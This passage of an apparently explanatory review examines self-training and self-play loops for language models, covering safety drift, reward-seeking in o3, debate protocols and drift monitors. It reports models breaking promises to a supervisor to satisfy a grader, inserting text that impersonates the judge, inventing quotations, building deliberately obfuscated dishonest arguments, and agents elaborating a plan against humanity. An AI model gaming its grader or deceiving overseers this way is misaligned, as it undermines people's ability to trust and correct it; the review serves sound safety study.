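2. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Therefore I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ), where I is mutual information, or how much the agents' state reveals about people's standards.
3. In each round, the agents produce N outputs and train to imitate them. If a safe behaviour has probability q, all N outputs will lack it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ.
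4. When neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the training data, the behaviour is assumed to become less likely.
5. Rare safe behaviours therefore fade, and the distance from π* grows.

Suppose the agents produce 10,000 outputs per round. A safe behaviour that appears on average once in 10,000 outputs will be missing from about 37% of rounds. If its frequency falls to one in 100,000, it will be missing from about 90%, so one decline can lead to another.

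Wang and colleagues support this with examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. In another, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. These examples don't test the argument. Moltbook isn't isolated, because people set up and instruct its agents, and none of the examples involves retraining a model.

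The more relevant experiment ran Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of self-training modelled on Dr. Zero. After each round, the researchers attacked the model with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to make it comply. The average harm in its responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In a second system, agents kept their weights fixed but stored summaries of their conversations. This system lost resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

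This agrees with Shao and colleagues' results, though the attacks already worked well before self-training began. Wang and colleagues don't describe a comparison run that used ordinary training data, so the decline could come from continued training in general. The original Dr. Zero agents also search Wikipedia, and if these agents did too, the loop was not isolated.

### What the argument leaves open

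The data processing inequality doesn't fully support Wang and colleagues' description of the information about safety as decreasing with every round. The theorem proves only that this information can't increase, so it could stay the same indefinitely.

A system can also get better at pursuing a goal without learning anything new about what the goal is. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play with the same definition of winning throughout. A model that starts with good information about human values could likewise get better at acting on it.

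A frozen rule or verifier makes the point more directly. Suppose the system's state includes a stored rule V that never changes. Then

I(π*; Θₜ) ≥ I(π*; V)

in every round, because the state always contains V. The agents' weights may forget what the rule says, but the system as a whole can't. Whether it behaves safely then depends on how good the rule is and whether training or a filter applies it. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest filtering the agents' outputs with hard-coded safety rules. They call such a filter external, but a filter fixed before the start brings in no new information afterwards, so it is compatible with a closed loop.

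Their measure of safety is also a poor match for what most people mean by the word. KL(π*‖Pₜ) grows whenever the agents stop producing some acceptable output, even if they replace it with another acceptable one. A system that answered every question with "I'm sorry, I can't help" would be useless but not dangerous, yet it would be infinitely far from π*.

The coverage part of the argument, in steps 3 to 5, is more persuasive because it gives a reason for safety to decline. It also fits the finding that harmless coding practice, which rarely includes refusals, is enough to weaken them. But the crucial step in the proof assumes that behaviours missing from the data tend to weaken, although training on one kind of behaviour can strengthen, weaken or preserve another.

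The argument also assumes that agents learn by imitating their own outputs, possibly after filtering them, so it covers some forms of self-training. In reinforcement learning, however, a rare behaviour can spread quickly if it earns a high reward, and training can directly make a bad behaviour less likely. Wang and colleagues' own experiment modelled on Dr. Zero uses reinforcement learning, so the simplest reading of their theorem doesn't cover it.

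The paper's formal conclusion is that isolated systems "typically" move away from the safety distribution, and only once parts of the safe set have become very rare. This is weaker than the title's claim that safety is "always vanishing". The weaker claim is plausible for loops whose rewards ignore safety, but it does not prove that a closed loop with a well-chosen, frozen safety rule must fail.

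### Learning to please the grader

Training can also change why a model behaves well, which is harder to notice than a drop in refusals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. This is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat that hacked its reward by going in circles for points, without any concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it does what people wanted.

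If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

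In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

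The late version was much more willing to do whatever it thought the grader wanted, even if it was dishonest. In tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, later versions increasingly chose what the grader preferred over what users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law preferred, across 14 sets of tasks. Their choices among those other three changed comparatively little, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said. The trend was strong on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others.

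The effect seen in o3 may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it is more a reason to doubt that the o3 result generalises than to doubt the result itself.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

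A simplified example shows why. Suppose a trick that works on one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and both earn the same reward when they work. Suppose a full training run multiplies the weight of a strategy that always works by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If there are ten equally frequent kinds, the trick works on only a tenth of the tasks, so its weight grows by a factor of e, while the weight of reward-seeking still grows by e¹⁰. Reward-seeking ends up about eight times as common as the trick.

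None of this is direct evidence about self-play. Højmark and colleagues do not describe the o3 run as self-play, and an agent that knows only a Go board has no beliefs about graders. The concern applies to language models that can reason about how a loop scores them. Proposer–solver loops may be especially exposed to it, because researchers reward variety in the tasks to stop the curriculum from collapsing. In a self-judging loop, the model may also be unusually good at predicting its grader, since the grader is a copy of itself.

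A grounded reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If Python checks every answer correctly, a model that tries to satisfy the checker and one that tries to be right will earn the same reward, so the reward won't favor either one during training. The difference would appear only later, when a user asks for something that no program checks.

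## How little outside signal is enough to keep a loop on course?

A self-play loop can lose accuracy, variety or safety while its own scores keep rising. Having people check every answer would limit training to the speed of their checking, so researchers have looked for ways to steer a loop with much less outside information.

| Proposal | What comes from outside | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among many games | Verdicts on whole games | Once per game, possibly after play |
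| Debate | Verdicts on short arguments | For a sample of debates |
| Human examples | A few thousand questions with answers | Once, before training |
| Documents | A collection of texts | Once, before training |
| Drift monitor | Human labels on a few test tasks | Once, to set the alarm |
| Audit | Scores on questions with known answers | At intervals the team chooses |

### Judging games instead of answers

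Schaul proposes building a closed loop out of language games. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for how one or more players exchange text, with a score for each player at the end. He thinks it would be very hard to design one reliable score for everything people want, but that many narrow games could each have a reliable score. A "meta-critic" would decide which games the agent plays.

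The meta-critic judges only whether a game does more good than harm, not individual answers, and it can do so after the agent has played the game for a while. Schaul argues that noticing bad behaviour afterwards may be much easier than designing a game that prevents it.

This greatly reduces the number of judgements. If an agent plays 100 games a million times each, the games' rules produce 100 million scores, but the meta-critic gives only 100 verdicts. People could supply that many and take their time over each one.

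Each verdict on a game is harder to reach than a grade, though, because it depends on all the game's effects on the agent, including those on its behaviour outside the game. Suppose each of 50 games lowers a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by half a percentage point. A safety test with a margin of error of two points could miss any single game's effect, so the meta-critic might keep all 50. If the effects add up, the refusal rate falls by 25 points. Testing the model after all 50 games would reveal the fall, but not which games to drop. The meta-critic also can't select for honesty if no game in the collection rewards it.

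So the individual scores can be less precise, but the meta-critic's judgments must now be aligned with what people want, and inside a closed system the meta-critic is another proxy. Schaul suggests that validation tasks resembling the ones the observer cares about could guide the choice of games. He leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress could guide it instead, though that measure ignores whether a skill is useful or harmful. Schaul reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well a meta-critic would work in practice.

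### Debate as self-play with a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a language game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and this verdict is the outside signal. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

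"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, without knowing every fact about both places.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent that lies will lose to one that points out the lie, and self-play should push both towards honesty.

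A counting problem shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can't count them, so Alice also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half to be split again. After 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

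"AI Safety via Debate" describes AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't evaluate a strong player's move, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

People wouldn't have to judge every debate, because a model could learn to predict human verdicts from a sample and judge the rest. That keeps the outside signal small, but the predictor is a learned reward model, so the debaters could learn to exploit its errors.

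The minimax guarantee for two-player games covers only how well an agent does with the judge. If the judge prefers a confident lie to a hesitant truth, the best strategy is to lie confidently. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may believe what they want to hear. They also worry that training could cycle, because once both agents are honest, they might lose the ability to expose lies, and lying would start to win again.

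### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in every role and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is not prime. A mathematical test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime picks a value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

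Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Some of the claims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the flaw only 1% of the time, so the argument will look nearly the same as a long honest one.

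*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the debater with the correct answer can win using limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of examining only the disputed part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers another way for Bob to protect himself. Alice breaks her argument into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a part and claim that Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably make a correct claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can protect himself this way without using much more computation than Alice.

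This protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a true conclusion requires 1,000 steps to all hold, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the errors are independent, the probability that every step holds is only 37%, and Alice would struggle to show that 99.9% is too low for any one step. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. She could build one from several independent pieces of evidence.

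The proof requires stability for accepting true answers but not for rejecting false ones. (A July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability because the earlier one caused an error in the main theorem.) The protocol therefore makes debate safer against hidden flaws by not relying on delicate arguments, and it is unclear how many important questions can be answered without them.

### People as judges, and models as judges

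In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe.

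| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All of these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. People who questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, so part of its gain may be a return towards the 50% expected from guessing.

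Verdicts were also more often correct when people were confident in them. In a pooled sample, 61% of individual verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 74% when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A training loop could use only the confident verdicts, though it would then need to collect more verdicts overall.

When models act as judges, the benefit of debate depends on which models are paired. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising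 them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), using a frozen, weaker Gemini model as the judge. One model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters.

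When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. A model trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and Alice's peak without Bob. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a team without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

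Bob could hack the judge too. In early runs, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

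No person gave a verdict during this training, so it was a closed loop with a frozen judge. The result is good evidence that a critic can slow reward hacking in mathematics. But the experiments with human judges involved no training, so neither they nor this training tested whether occasional human verdicts would keep debaters honest over a long run, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

### A few thousand examples, or a pile of documents

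Outside information can also enter as material for the tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* presents R-Few, which adds human-labelled examples to R-Zero, the loop whose answer key comes from majority votes. The examples are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 web questions and answers in WebInstruct. The Challenger receives up to five of them before it writes a question. The Solver trains on both these examples and the Challenger's questions, concentrating on those of medium difficulty. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, similarly kept human games in its objective throughout self-play.

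*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as the outside signal. A Challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer based on the text. A Solver then has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger therefore has information that the Solver may lack, and the answer key doesn't depend on the Solver's own votes.

The R-Few paper compares these methods by their average scores on nine benchmarks:

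| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the examples did about as well as General-Reasoner with all of them. The smaller model still benefited from more examples. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the same 1% or 5%, so some of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come from practice on correct answers. The SPICE scores come from SPICE's own paper, so small differences between SPICE and R-Few are hard to interpret.

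R-Few also reduced drift in the questions. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It recovered later, but only as the questions became extremely long, which adds new word pairs without adding new ideas. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The comparison is direct evidence that a small amount of human material can prevent this kind of drift. But the Solver trained for only 100 steps, and variety in wording doesn't measure whether the majority-vote labels stayed accurate.

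For SPICE, the evidence is that documents increase the gain from training, not that they prevent a collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 35.8 on the paper's benchmarks and reached 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the documents but replaced their Challenger's reward with Absolute Zero's. This version also scored 40.7, compared with 44.9 for the full method, so good source material doesn't make up for a poor way of choosing tasks. Nothing outside the model checks whether the Challenger has understood the passage, and a misreading produces a wrong answer key.

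In both systems, the choice of material influences what the model learns. SPICE averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning when it used only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when it used only general documents. People can therefore direct a loop towards a subject with little effort by choosing its material. But these benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge, so the results don't show whether a few thousand examples of good refusals would preserve a model's safety training.

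### Measuring drift

A team can also let the loop run and monitor how far the system drifts. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines four kinds of change in a model's outputs: meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers fitted these weights to human judgements of drift on a small set of tasks. A run stops if the index passes a calibrated threshold, given as 0.44. It also stops if quality levels off, if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if the outputs violate every constraint.

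Qwen3-8B went through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks. Its quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions about truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the threshold.

The truthfulness tasks nevertheless produced 170 violations of the separate constraints, including 91 fabrications. A drift index, like a KL penalty, measures how far a system has moved, not whether it has improved. An invented fact can closely resemble a real one in wording, format and subject, so it may barely move the index, while correcting a badly wrong answer could move it a lot.

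The reported numbers also call for caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18. Its main results don't include a run without the safeguards for comparison, so they don't show that the monitor prevented anything.

### When an audit starts to steer

An audit against true answers measures something people care about, so it avoids the main weakness of a drift index. Zhou's held-out audit could expose false progress because its true answers were not used in training. If a team uses an audit to decide when to stop, which version to keep or which games to play, the audit becomes part of the feedback, even if its score never enters the reward.

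Choosing the version with the best score favours versions that scored well by luck. Suppose a run produces 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tests each on its own random set of 100 questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best will be around 81%. The team would see an 11-point improvement that doesn't exist. With 10,000 questions per version, the best score would be about 71%.

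Making an audit larger doesn't help it catch problems it isn't designed to detect. If it checks only final answers, it can't help a team avoid versions that reach those answers by bad reasoning. Schaul's validation tasks would have the same limitation if the meta-critic used them to choose games. The agent would gradually adapt to the validation tasks, including their gaps.

Still, an occasional audit is much harder to over-optimise than a reward. Twenty decisions about whether to stop or continue can pass at most 20 bits about the audit into training, while a reward can provide millions. Less frequent audits reveal less but give the system more time to go wrong between checks. A small audit can be enough to decide when to stop a run, as Shafayat and colleagues found in majority-vote training.

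Teams also use what they observe to change the rules of the next run, as Kenton and colleagues did with Bob's word limit and Bailey and colleagues did with their Guide's instructions. Such repairs fix the failures people notice, so after many rounds the remaining failures will tend to be the hardest to see.

One precaution is to keep two sets of audit questions, one for making decisions during training and one that nobody uses until the end. If the final test goes badly and the team changes the training in response, the second set has also influenced training, and the next run needs a new one. A loop meant to run indefinitely will therefore keep needing new audit questions from outside the loop.
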